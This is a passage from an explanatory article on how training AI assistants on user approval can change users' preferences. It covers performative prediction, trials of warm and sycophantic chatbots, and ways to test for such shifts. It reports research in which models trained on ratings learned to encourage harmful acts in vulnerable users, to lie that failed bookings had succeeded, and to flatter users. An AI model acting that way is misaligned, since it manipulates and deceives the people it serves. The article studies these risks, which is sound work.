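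In this case the errors were in the reward model's scores rather than users' judgments, but users' own ratings can also be unreliable. Nie and colleagues found that people typically pressed thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the assistant was thanking them or wishing them good night. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore favored flattery, which the team compares to the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Users also tended to press the button after the final answer but not after a clarifying question, which favors long answers over asking what someone means. The team used predicted thumbs-ups only to help select training examples, not to train the chatbot directly.

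### Losing the users who are hard to please

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news outlet that publishes inflammatory stories. Moderate readers leave and readers with extreme views stay. A system that recommends stories may then appear to have improved because the remaining readers' clicks are easier to predict.

Some common metrics can rise when less active users leave. Meta's measure of engagement depth, for example, is an average over only the people who used the product during the test. Suppose half of 100 users send 10 messages a week and the other half send 30, for an average of 20. If 20 of the light users leave, the average rises to 22.5, although nobody is sending more messages.

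Meta also measures engagement breadth, which takes into account people who stay away, so it would fall in this example. In version 11's test, breadth rose by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, so departures can't explain the gain in depth. However, the tests lasted only seven days, and people who slowly lose interest may take longer to leave.

### Retraining on data the model helped to create

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe the feedback loop mathematically. Let $\theta$ stand for the deployed model and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that people produce while it is in use. A developer who retrains on the latest data replaces the current model $\theta_t$ with

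$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, or the size of the error on one data point $Z$. The new model is the one that best fits the data from the old model's time in use. Once deployed, it may bring about different data, so the developer has to retrain again.

The retraining loop stops at a stable point, which is a model that stays the same when retrained on the data its deployment produces. A stable point is not necessarily the best model, because another model might have a lower loss on the data its own deployment produces.

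A version of the paper's own example shows the difference. Suppose a reward model predicts how often users will approve of warm answers and of plain ones. Users start out approving of 70% of warm answers. The more approval the reward model predicts for warmth, the warmer the assistant becomes, and the more its users come to like warmth. For every 10 points by which the prediction exceeds 50%, actual approval rises by 2 points. (Approval of plain answers is always 100% minus approval of warm ones.)

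| Reward model | Predicted approval of warm answers | Actual approval while in use | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| Retrained once | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Retrained twice | 74% | 74.8% | 0.189 |
| Stable point | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Lowest error | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The untrained model predicts 50%, and the data show 70%. After the first retraining, the model predicts 70%, which raises actual approval to 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 74%. After the second, it predicts 74%, and actual approval rises to 74.8%. Each round removes four fifths of the remaining distance to 75%, where the process settles. By then the model has raised approval of warm answers by 5 points, but its predictions match the data exactly, so a miscalibration check would find nothing wrong.

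The model with the lowest error predicts 83.3%, which is almost 7 points too high. Its error is still lower than the stable model's because its overestimate makes users' verdicts more alike and therefore easier to predict. In this framework, "best" means only that the model fits the data it brings about. Users might have been better off if their taste for warmth had not changed.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. RLHF probably violates the last condition. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that a small change in the reward model can lead to a very different language model, whose answers make up the next round's data.

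*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves convergence to a stable point without restricting how people respond. The proof covers any learning method whose average loss is, in the long run, no higher than that of the best single model in hindsight. Here too, the stable point may be a bad one.

In Meta's data, the comparisons changed quickly between rounds. A reward model trained on paid annotators' choices up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the choices in the September batch, but only 57.2% of those in the October batch. Adding the October data to its training raised its accuracy on October's choices to 72.1% and left its accuracy on September's almost unchanged. The October batch probably contained new kinds of conversations and answers, partly because a newer chatbot was in use, though the study doesn't separate the causes. If the annotators had reversed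 their preferences instead, training on October's choices should have lowered accuracy on September's.

This kind of loop can also make the answers worse with each round. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) separates how changing a language model affects its current reward score from how it affects the next reward model. Standard training ignores the second effect. The language model then learns to give poor answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, and feedback on those answers reinforces the errors. The team prevented this collapse in small controlled environments and with a Llama model of about one billion parameters by adding a training term that restrains the language model's influence on the next reward model.

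The theory of performative prediction assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever the developer deploys it. This assumption fits poorly when a model changes its users, since people who have used a flattering assistant for a year may respond to it differently from new users.

### When selection rewards influence

In the table above, retraining settled at 75% because each round did not account for the model's effect on users. A training method that did could reach the lower error at 83.3%. Krueger and colleagues study what causes a method to start exploiting this effect. By their definition, an incentive to influence users is present whenever influencing them would improve measured performance. The incentive is hidden if the training method wouldn't learn to act on it even with unlimited experience, and changing the method can reveal it.

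In one of two very simple tests, called unit tests, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess is always zero. However, if its guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but it lowers the expected squared error at the next step by 1 if the first number normally has a variance of 1. The program is supposed to predict the numbers well without making them easier to predict, so it fails the test to the extent that it guesses above 0.5.

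In the other test, a program plays a game in which cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round. The researchers set the program to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should never cooperate. An assistant could face a similar choice if a slightly worse answer today made its user easier to please tomorrow.

With ordinary training, programs almost always passed both tests. When the team added meta-learning, in which a second process adjusts how the first one learns, the programs often failed. The main meta-learning method was population-based training, which trains many programs at once and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Ordinary training corrects a program only for its error at the current step, so later benefits don't affect it. Population-based training compares programs after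 several steps. By then, a program that happened to guess above 0.5 has easier numbers to predict and a better score, so the method copies it. Larger populations and more frequent selection led to more failures.

Programs also failed when selection happened after every step, even though this left no time for a delayed benefit. The researchers' explanation is that a program that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it is already receiving the benefit when the method compares scores. For a similar reason, a standard learning method called Q-learning kept cooperating in three of five runs without meta-learning.

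A proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any investment it makes benefits another program. This reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, except in a population of ten with selection at every step, where programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It didn't work well in a more complex simulation of a news recommender, where seeing an article increased a simulated user's interest in its topic and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The researchers had programmed how users responded to articles, so the simulation shows that selection can amplify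 a model's influence on its users, but not how strong that influence is in real life.

Companies also select among models. Meta trained its chatbot one reply at a time but compared versions by users' engagement over a week. A version that made people more attached during that week would have had an advantage, even though no single training step rewarded attachment. The published results don't show that this happened, and with about one new version a month, there are far fewer versions to select from than in a large simulated population.

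### Training on simulated users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a language model learns when it is trained only to get good ratings from users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. In each round, the researchers trained the model on conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then collected new conversations with the updated model. The experiments used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

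In therapy-style conversations, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again, and gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them. In a booking task, the chatbot's booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error. In a third setting, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and their later ratings depended on what they did next. In the last setting, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions.

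The original model behaved well in almost all of these situations, except for some requests for advice. Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged drug use and violence, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful choices, and agreed with extreme political views. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 series, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behavior.

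Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the team repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, only some of whom were vulnerable. Each user's background included hints about their character, such as whether they were easily convinced or made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. Treating the two groups differently produces the highest ratings, because the other 98% would give harmful encouragement low ratings. The result also held when the background didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

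This would be hard to see in the overall approval rate, and a developer could easily mistake the slight rise for an improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change even when all users were vulnerable. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

The safeguards Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Mixing safety examples into the training data, even when they made up 75% of it, improved the model's scores on the standard tests but barely reduced the harmful behavior in therapy conversations. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York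 in such weather.

### What simulated users can and cannot show

The experiments show that a model can learn through training to identify and exploit vulnerable users, if such users exist and reward it for doing so. A simulation suits this test because the researchers know exactly which users are vulnerable and nothing else changes between rounds. An equivalent trial with real people would require deploying a chatbot that encourages addicts to relapse.

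A simulation can't show how many real users are vulnerable, because the researchers chose that number and wrote the instructions for how each group should rate. They describe the setting with advice on first-time harmful behavior as unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users rate this way. That seems plausible, but the size of that minority determines how strong the incentive is in practice. Real users can also find out at the airport that they have no ticket, and then complain or cancel their subscription.

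The simulated users' preferences didn't change either. Conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and each user started afresh. In the advice setting, the chatbot influenced what users did before they gave a rating, but only within that conversation. The experiments are therefore mainly evidence that a model can learn to win approval from people whose preferences stay fixed, and they provide little evidence about whether it can gradually change what people want.

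Some evidence for the milder forms of this behavior comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF made models better at misleading human evaluators about factual and coding questions. They expect individual users to be easier to exploit than paid raters, because a model usually knows nothing about its rater but can learn a lot about a user from their messages. Meta's later experience supports part of the argument, since real users' thumbs-ups did favor flattery. But Meta did not train directly on them, and its report doesn't cover whether the chatbot treated vulnerable users differently.

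### When the model and its users change each other

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a company repeatedly retrains a generative model on the outputs its users choose, while the users' preferences move toward what the generative model produces. The user simulations don't cover this case.

In each round, users see $K$ outputs and pick one. Each possible output $x$ has a list of features $\varphi(x)$, such as its tone or topic, and a vector $w_t$ describes which features users currently like. The probability of picking an output is proportional to $e^{\tau \langle w_t, \varphi(x)\rangle}$, where the inner product $\langle w_t, \varphi(x)\rangle$ measures how well the output matches the users' taste and $\tau$ how consistently they follow it. With two outputs, this is the Bradley–Terry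 model. The system then changes according to two rules:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \eta\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x)$$

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$$

The first rule gives the share $p$ of each output after retraining. $H_t(x)$ is the share of users' picks that are $x$ divided by the share of the model's outputs that are $x$, so $p_t H_t$ is the mix of outputs that users picked. A fraction $\eta$ of the training data comes from these picks, and the rest is fixed reference data, such as human-written text. In the second rule, users' taste moves a fraction $\beta$ of the way toward the average features $\bar\varphi$ of the new model's output.

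Suppose an assistant can only give warm or plain answers. Its users like both equally, but it happens to give warm answers 60% of the time. Users choose between two answers ($K = 2$), the company trains only on their picks ($\eta = 1$), $\tau$ is 5, and $\beta$ is 0.5. In the first round users have no preference, so the share of warm answers stays at 60%, but their taste for warmth rises from 0.50 to 0.55. They now choose the warm answer in 62% of pairs that contain one of each, and after the next retraining 66% of answers are warm. Two rounds later the share is 90%.

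If the users had stayed indifferent, the share of warm answers would have remained at 60%. If the assistant had started with 40% warm answers, its answers would have become plain. Whether the answers become warm or plain, users' average match with them rises, from 0.50 to 0.73 over these four rounds, so satisfaction appears to improve throughout.

Wei and colleagues prove that, with no reference data, the system can settle on any single output, and users' taste will come to match it completely. This will happen if the output starts close enough to dominating both in the model and in users' taste. It happens faster when users see more candidates per round, because they can be more selective. The result requires that no other output has exactly the same features, since users couldn't tell the two apart.

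With enough reference data, the system always reaches the same end point, wherever it starts. This keeps the output from collapsing, but it doesn't preserve what users originally wanted. At the end point, users' taste equals the average features of the model's output, so the company's choice of reference data and how much of it to use determine what people end up liking. The paper treats this as a design tool and gives a method for finding the cheapest reference data that keep chosen features above a minimum level.

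"Enough" is an extreme requirement in the proof. The fraction of training data that comes from users' picks has to satisfy

$$\eta < \frac{1}{4e^{2\tau} + (2+4\tau)\,e^{4\tau}}$$

Even if users choose almost at random ($\tau$ near zero), their picks may make up at most a sixth of the training data. At $\tau = 5$, the limit is less than one example in ten billion. These limits assume the worst case, and much less reference data was enough in the team's experiments.

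In experiments with an image generator, a formula simulated users' choices. When the simulated users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplane images rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds of training only on their picks. When they initially preferred cats, cat images became dominant instead. With either initial preference, all ten kinds of image stayed near their original shares if real photographs made up 90% of each round's training data.

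These runs are weaker evidence for changing preferences than they might seem. The team set $\beta$ to 0.01, so after 20 rounds the initial preference still made up 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of users' taste. The runs mostly show a model adapting to its users, which earlier theories with fixed preferences also predict. In further runs, the team varied $\beta$, which changed how fast preferences shifted, and found the same lock-in.

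The theory also treats all users as having the same taste, and assumes that the company can observe this taste and the relevant features exactly. In the main theory, preferences change only in response to the model and always move toward its average output, so people have no tendency to return to their old tastes or get bored. If real users tire of warm answers, this could slow or reverse the takeover in the example. The value of $\beta$ for real users is also unknown, and measuring it requires studies that follow the same people over time.

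## How do people's ratings and preferences change after weeks with an AI?

Several trials published since late 2025 followed the same people through days or weeks of conversation with an AI and repeatedly asked them the same questions. These trials come closer than simulations to measuring β, which in Wei and colleagues' model is the speed at which users' taste moves toward what an AI gives them.

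When researchers in these trials randomly assign people to different versions of an AI, a difference between the groups shows the effect of the version. If ratings change over time in every group, the AI may be the cause, but people may also have tired of the study or run out of interesting things to discuss.

### A warm manner loses some of its appeal

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person used one of five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions' answers included jokes, claims of feelings and personal experience, and expressions of interest in a lasting bond, a style the team calls relationship-seeking.

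To make the versions, the team changed the model's internal calculations. At one point in its processing, the model represents text as a long list of numbers $a$. The team replaced it with

$$a' = a + \lambda v$$

where $v$ is a fixed list called a steering vector. They trained $v$ on pairs of warm and cold replies, so that adding it makes warm replies more likely and subtracting it makes cold ones more likely. The five versions used λ from −1 to +1. Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can talk a model out of those. In tests where a simulated user asked for a different manner, models with written instructions moved by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of warmth, while strongly steered ones moved by less than 0.25.

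After each conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the AI was, from 0 to 100. In the first session, people with a warm version rated it 11 points more engaging than people with a cold version did. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so the gap narrowed by 0.36 points a session. Slightly more than half of the narrowing came from the rise in ratings of the cold versions.

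Psychologists use the term "habituation" for a response that weakens as something is repeated. General tiredness with the study probably doesn't explain the narrowing, because participants were randomly assigned to versions and ratings moved in opposite directions. Helpfulness ratings didn't follow the same pattern. They were almost equal for warm and cold versions on average (0.22 points apart), and that difference didn't change significantly during the month.

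Appeal peaked at a warmth setting (λ) of 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. The team puts the median model released in 2025 at about 0.28 on this scale. A company that compares a warm assistant with an ordinary one would probably see a gap smaller than the trial's 11 points, because the trial mainly compared warm versions with deliberately cold ones. Steering toward warmth also made the model much more sycophantic on standard tests, so participants may have responded partly to the model agreeing with them.

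### Liking an AI less and wanting it more

Research on addiction distinguishes liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from wanting, the desire to continue or repeat it. The two usually rise and fall together, but someone may keep checking a phone app they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by people's ratings of how engaging and likeable the AI was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, or how strongly people agreed each week that they felt sad their conversations were over.

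Averaged over the month, separation distress was 6 points higher (out of 100) with the warm versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. Most of that rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI. Participants' feeling that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. At the end, people who had used a warm version rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. The warm versions had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health.

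The team also looked for signs of attachment in people's behavior. It told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, and 44% chose it. In a separate study, 1,506 other people had only one session with the AI, and the odds of a goodbye were about half as high, but people were not randomly assigned to the two studies. On average, warm versions of the AI did not get more goodbyes than cold ones, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

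The trial also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. For 23%, liking fell while wanting rose, which the team describes as a signal of dependency. The warm versions increased the risk of this pattern, affecting about one additional person in every 23. The dependency label should be read cautiously because the sorting counts any rise or fall, however small. Wanting rose for 56% of the people whose liking fell and 77% of those whose liking rose, so liking and wanting still moved in the same direction for most participants overall.

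These results only partly fit the theory of Wei and colleagues. People with a cold version did come to like it more, and people with a warm one became more interested in AI companionship. But people found the warm versions less engaging as the weeks passed, which the theory doesn't account for.

### What a first-session rating leaves out

Developers usually collect preferences from single conversations, where people's preference for warm AIs is strongest. A reward model trained on such data will overestimate how much people enjoy warmth after a month of use. Kirk and colleagues suggest this may help explain why current models are so sociable and sycophantic.

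People can initially prefer the option they later rate lower. The team also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or UK policy. In the first session, people rated emotional conversations 2.6 points more engaging, but this advantage shrank by 0.22 points per session. On the fitted line, it disappears around the thirteenth session, and by the twentieth, policy conversations are about 1.6 points more engaging.

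Because of habituation, the overall ratings on a dashboard can also shift when the mix of new and experienced users changes. Suppose a company compares a warm and a cold assistant, and the warm one leads by 11 points among new users and 4 points among experienced ones. If new users give 60% of the ratings, the overall lead is 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 4 = 8.2 points. If growth slows and new users give only 20%, the lead drops to 5.4 points, even though both groups judge exactly as before. The company should therefore chart ratings separately by how many conversations each user has had.

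Some effects may not appear after a single session. People who had one conversation with a warm version of the AI were no more interested in AI companionship a month later than people who had one with a cold version. However, they answered after four weeks without the AI, while participants in the longer trial answered on their last day of using it. The difference between the studies could therefore reflect how recently people had talked to the AI as well as how often.

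### Choosing an AI over a person

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) asked people whether they would rather talk to an AI or a person, which ratings of answers don't show. In two online experiments, people recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other, regardless of their choice. The AI was GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second.

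Afterwards, 70.1% of the 529 people who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of the 415 who had talked to a stranger. It would be easy to conclude that one chat with an AI raised its popularity by 25 points. But the published counts show that 67.7% of the first group had already chosen an AI before the chat, so their share rose by only 2 points. In the second group it fell from 62.2% to 45.5%. Most of the difference came from people who met a stranger and then became more willing to talk to one. (The comparison is also less clean than a simple random assignment, because the team had to exclude more of the human chats, often over technical problems or very short exchanges.)

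People who wanted an AI and got one rated the conversation higher than people who wanted a human and got an AI. An AI judge rated the replies to both groups equally empathetic, so the difference probably came from how people received them. If an assistant's users come to prefer AI for personal matters, its ratings could rise even if its answers don't improve.

Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, with a person, so the percentages choosing each can add up to more than 100%.

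| Assigned topics | Would choose an AI, day 1 → day 28 | Would choose a person, day 1 → day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The effects for the whole sample are small by the usual standards (a Cohen's d of 0.12, or 0.12 standard deviations). The comparison between topics is more informative. All three groups used ChatGPT every day and answered the same surveys, but the non-personal group barely changed, so familiarity with the product alone can't explain the shift. After adjustment for people's initial answers, the odds of choosing an AI at the end were three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and the odds of choosing a person were 44% lower.

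The analysis includes only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the trial, partly because many missed daily tasks or surveys. The remaining groups already differed on day 1, when 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group would have chosen an AI. With about 330 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the exclusions may have left different kinds of people in each group. The analysis adjusts for people's initial preference but not for everything that might go with it.

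### Three weeks with an AI that agrees

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 US adults took part in a three-week trial. Three groups had twelve conversations with a version of GPT-4o about personal problems, such as whether to end a friendship. One version affirmed the user's views, a neutral one presented several perspectives, and a challenging one questioned the user's reasoning. A fourth group used no AI and only completed surveys at the beginning and end.

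Throughout the three weeks, people felt more understood by the sycophantic version than by the neutral one, found it more helpful and felt better after using it. The feeling of being understood grew with both versions, and faster with the sycophantic one, although neither kept any memory of earlier conversations. The other ratings people gave after each session, such as mood and certainty, stayed flat or fell slightly.

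All groups still preferred friends and family to the AI for advice, but the sycophantic version weakened that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the neutral version. This difference appeared early and persisted. People who used the sycophantic version were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they reported spending as much time with others. The team had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so that result needs replication.

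Ratings of the AI alone would have favored the sycophantic version throughout and would not have revealed this effect on people's social lives. Asking people to choose between the versions would also have favored the sycophantic one. In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. These people tended to say it understood them best, and they were more likely than those who picked the challenging version to say their choice was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

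### Why do ratings rise in some trials and fall in others?

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team had people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had no information about some participants, summaries of earlier conversations with others, and a questionnaire-based profile of the rest. The 992 people in the analysis felt closer to the chatbot with each session and found it more competent and useful, by about 0.15 points a session. These ratings rose equally fast in all three groups, so personalisation didn't cause the increase. Ratings of how appropriate the chatbot's answers were didn't change.

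| Trial | Length | Differences between randomly assigned groups | Changes over time across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 20 conversations in 4 weeks | Warm versions were more engaging, but less so over time; more separation distress | Separation distress rose; feeling understood fell |
| Shi and colleagues | Daily for 28 days | Personal and open-ended topics moved people toward AI | Little change with non-personal topics |
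| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 conversations in 3 weeks | Sycophantic version felt more understanding; lower social satisfaction | Feeling understood rose with sycophantic and neutral versions |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 conversations in 5 days | Personalisation did not affect closeness, competence or usefulness | Closeness, competence and usefulness rose |

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people came to find the AI less engaging but just as helpful. But people's sense that the AI understood them fell in that trial and rose in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, even though both teams asked about much the same thing.

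The length and timing of the trials may explain more. Kirk and colleagues asked about understanding only at the end of each week, so their first measurement came after the fifth conversation. By then, the trial by Akbulut and colleagues would have been over. People may get to know an AI in the first few days and then gradually lose interest, in which case both teams could be right. The sycophancy trial lasted three weeks, so it is harder to fit into this account. But its analysis used a straight line fitted to all twelve sessions, which would slope upward even if the whole rise had come early.

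The tasks also differed. Half of the participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues discussed government policy with an AI that argued for one side, which gave it little chance to show understanding. In the other two trials, everyone asked for personal advice. The models differed too, which matters because engagement in the trial by Kirk and colleagues fell with warm versions and rose with cold ones. To separate these explanations, a team could ask the same questions after every conversation for at least a month, with several models and both kinds of topic.

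People's experience with other chatbots may also affect how they rate a new one. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 users of the companion apps Replika and Character.ai talked to a plain chatbot once a week. Their impressions of their own companion predicted their impressions of the new chatbot, and the two became more alike from the third week. The study had no comparison group, and only 84 people completed the fourth week. If those who left saw the two chatbots most differently, their departure could explain some of the convergence.

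### How long to follow users, and what to ask them

A one-week test is too short to detect this kind of habituation. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the fitted lines still put the warm versions about 9.6 points ahead in the fifth session. A company that chose between versions after a seven-day test like Meta's would see little of the later decline. Four weeks of regular use is a sensible minimum, but even that doesn't show where the trend ends, because the gap was still closing when the trial stopped. Another survey some weeks after people stop using the AI would show whether changes in their preferences last.

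Developers should use approval as only one of several measures. They could ask separately whether a conversation was enjoyable and whether it was useful, because in the trials only enjoyment showed habituation to warmth. They could also ask people whether they would miss the assistant, whom they would turn to with a personal problem, and how satisfied they are with their relationships. More frequent use alone is ambiguous, since it could mean that the assistant is useful or that people want it more while enjoying it less.

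Some of these measures should come from behavior. Shi and colleagues recorded whom people said they would turn to, which may differ from whom they actually turn to. People can also misjudge what they have already done. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, participants whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations didn't report more intimate conversations than the other participants. But in the logs, the number of personal details they shared grew faster than it did for the others, although this result was exploratory.

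Payment affects who stays in a study. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing weeks, and 91% of those who began the conversations reached the final session. Ibrahim and colleagues paid a median of $12 an hour with a $10 completion bonus, and 84% of people in the AI groups finished. Akbulut and colleagues paid $20 an hour and a $4 bonus, and about 10% of participants dropped out. None of the three teams found a significant difference in dropout between versions, so dropout probably doesn't explain the results of their main comparisons.

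Users of a real product can leave when they get bored. The average then covers only the people who stay, as in the previous section's example of light users, so it could hide a decline that a paid trial would show.

In all these trials, people rated conversations they had just had, each one different. A falling rating could therefore mean that someone's standard had changed, as may have happened on Chatbot Arena, or that the later conversations were duller. To tell which, a developer could have participants judge the same saved answers in the first and fourth weeks, including side-by-side choices between warm and plain answers. If people who had used a warm assistant shifted toward the warm answers more than people who had used a plain assistant, the assistant would have changed their taste, and the size of the difference would give a first estimate of β.

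## How can one test whether the model caused the shift?

Suppose approval of an assistant falls from 80% to 76% and a CUSUM chart raises an alarm. A rival's better product may have raised people's expectations (an intrinsic shift), or months of using the assistant may have raised them (a model-induced shift). Both could produce exactly the same ratings, and the chart uses only ratings, so no choice of threshold could tell them apart.

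Knowing which part of the data changed doesn't identify the cause either. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a hospital triage system that changes which patients arrive, although the link between symptoms and illnesses stays the same. An ageing population would also change the mix of patients, but the system wouldn't be the cause. Similarly, a developer might show that approval fell because prompts moved from coding to personal advice, but still not know whether the assistant had encouraged people to confide in it. The shift may not even be real, since faulty data processing can produce the same apparent shift as a change in the population, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*.

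### Two versions, four weeks and the same saved answers

To measure what a model did to its users, we need to know how they would have rated answers if they had used something else. Let $Y_i(A)$ be the rating that user $i$ would give after four weeks with model A, and $Y_i(B)$ the rating after four weeks with model B. We can never observe both for the same person. But if chance decides who uses which model, the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured, so

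$$E[Y \mid \text{assigned to A}] - E[Y \mid \text{assigned to B}] = E[Y(A) - Y(B)]$$

A rival's release or a news story reaches both groups and so cancels out of the difference.

In the basic experiment, everyone first rates a set of saved answers from 0 to 100. Two randomly assigned groups then use different models for four weeks and rate the same answers again, without knowing which model wrote them. The table shows invented results and includes a third random group that uses no assistant.

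| Group | Rating at the start | Rating after four weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 62 | −8 |
| Model B | 70 | 68 | −2 |
| No assistant | 70 | 69 | −1 |

Ratings fell by 8 points in group A, 2 points in group B, and 1 point in the group with no assistant. Using A rather than B therefore lowered ratings by 6 points. Without the third group, we couldn't tell why ratings fell in group B. Model B may have made people stricter, but they may also have become bored with the answers or heard about better AI elsewhere. Since ratings fell by 1 point even with no assistant, B caused only 1 point of the fall in its group, and A caused 7.

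Including the third group requires many more people because B's own effect is so small. If people's average ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, about 100 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference. Detecting a 1-point difference takes about 3,500 per group.

People who have used A for a month may recognize its style, so the saved answers should come from several models. The developer should also invite everyone back for the final rating, including people who stopped using their model. If A's strictest users quit and don't return, the groups will no longer be alike and A's effect will look smaller than it was.

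Frozen answers isolate a change in raters' standards or tastes. To find out whether a model changed what people ask or who gives feedback, the developer also has to compare the two groups' live prompts and response rates.

### Keeping some users on an old version

A four-week trial tests one pair of models, but a company may update its assistant every few weeks. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, describes a similar problem at platforms such as Facebook, which run thousands of A/B tests a day. These platforms keep a holdout group of users who receive none of the tested changes, and use it to measure the changes' combined effect over a long period.

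An assistant's developer could keep a random 1% of users on January's version all year. If, in December, everyone else rates the same saved answers 5 points lower than this group does, the year's updates together caused the difference. Separate tests of each update could easily miss this effect. If ten updates each lowered ratings by half a point, detecting the effect of any one of them would take about 14,000 people per group.

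The holdout can't show which update caused the shift. It also measures the effect relative to January's version, which continues to influence the holdout users. These users miss a year of improvements, and some may leave for a rival, so the developer should follow up with those who do. Holding back a fix for a dangerous fault would be hard to justify, but each fix the holdout group receives makes it a slightly less stable reference.

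### How Google measured what ads teach people

Google's search team had to separate an immediate effect from a learned one in its advertising experiments. People who often see poor ads may learn to ignore all ads, which the team calls ads blindness, while good ads can make them more willing to click. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why a long A/B test isn't enough. The two groups see different ads, which affects their clicks immediately, and this effect varies with the season and with other changes to the search page. Even small variations can hide the learned effect, and the team found it basically impossible to remove them with statistical models.

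They added a post-period after the test, in which both groups see the same kind of ads. Any difference that remains must come from what the groups experienced earlier. Comparing the groups in a pre-period, when they also see the same kind of ads, shows whether they were alike at the start.

An invented example shows how this would work for an assistant with a warm and a plain version.

| Period | Approval in the first group | Approval in the second group |
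|---|---|---|
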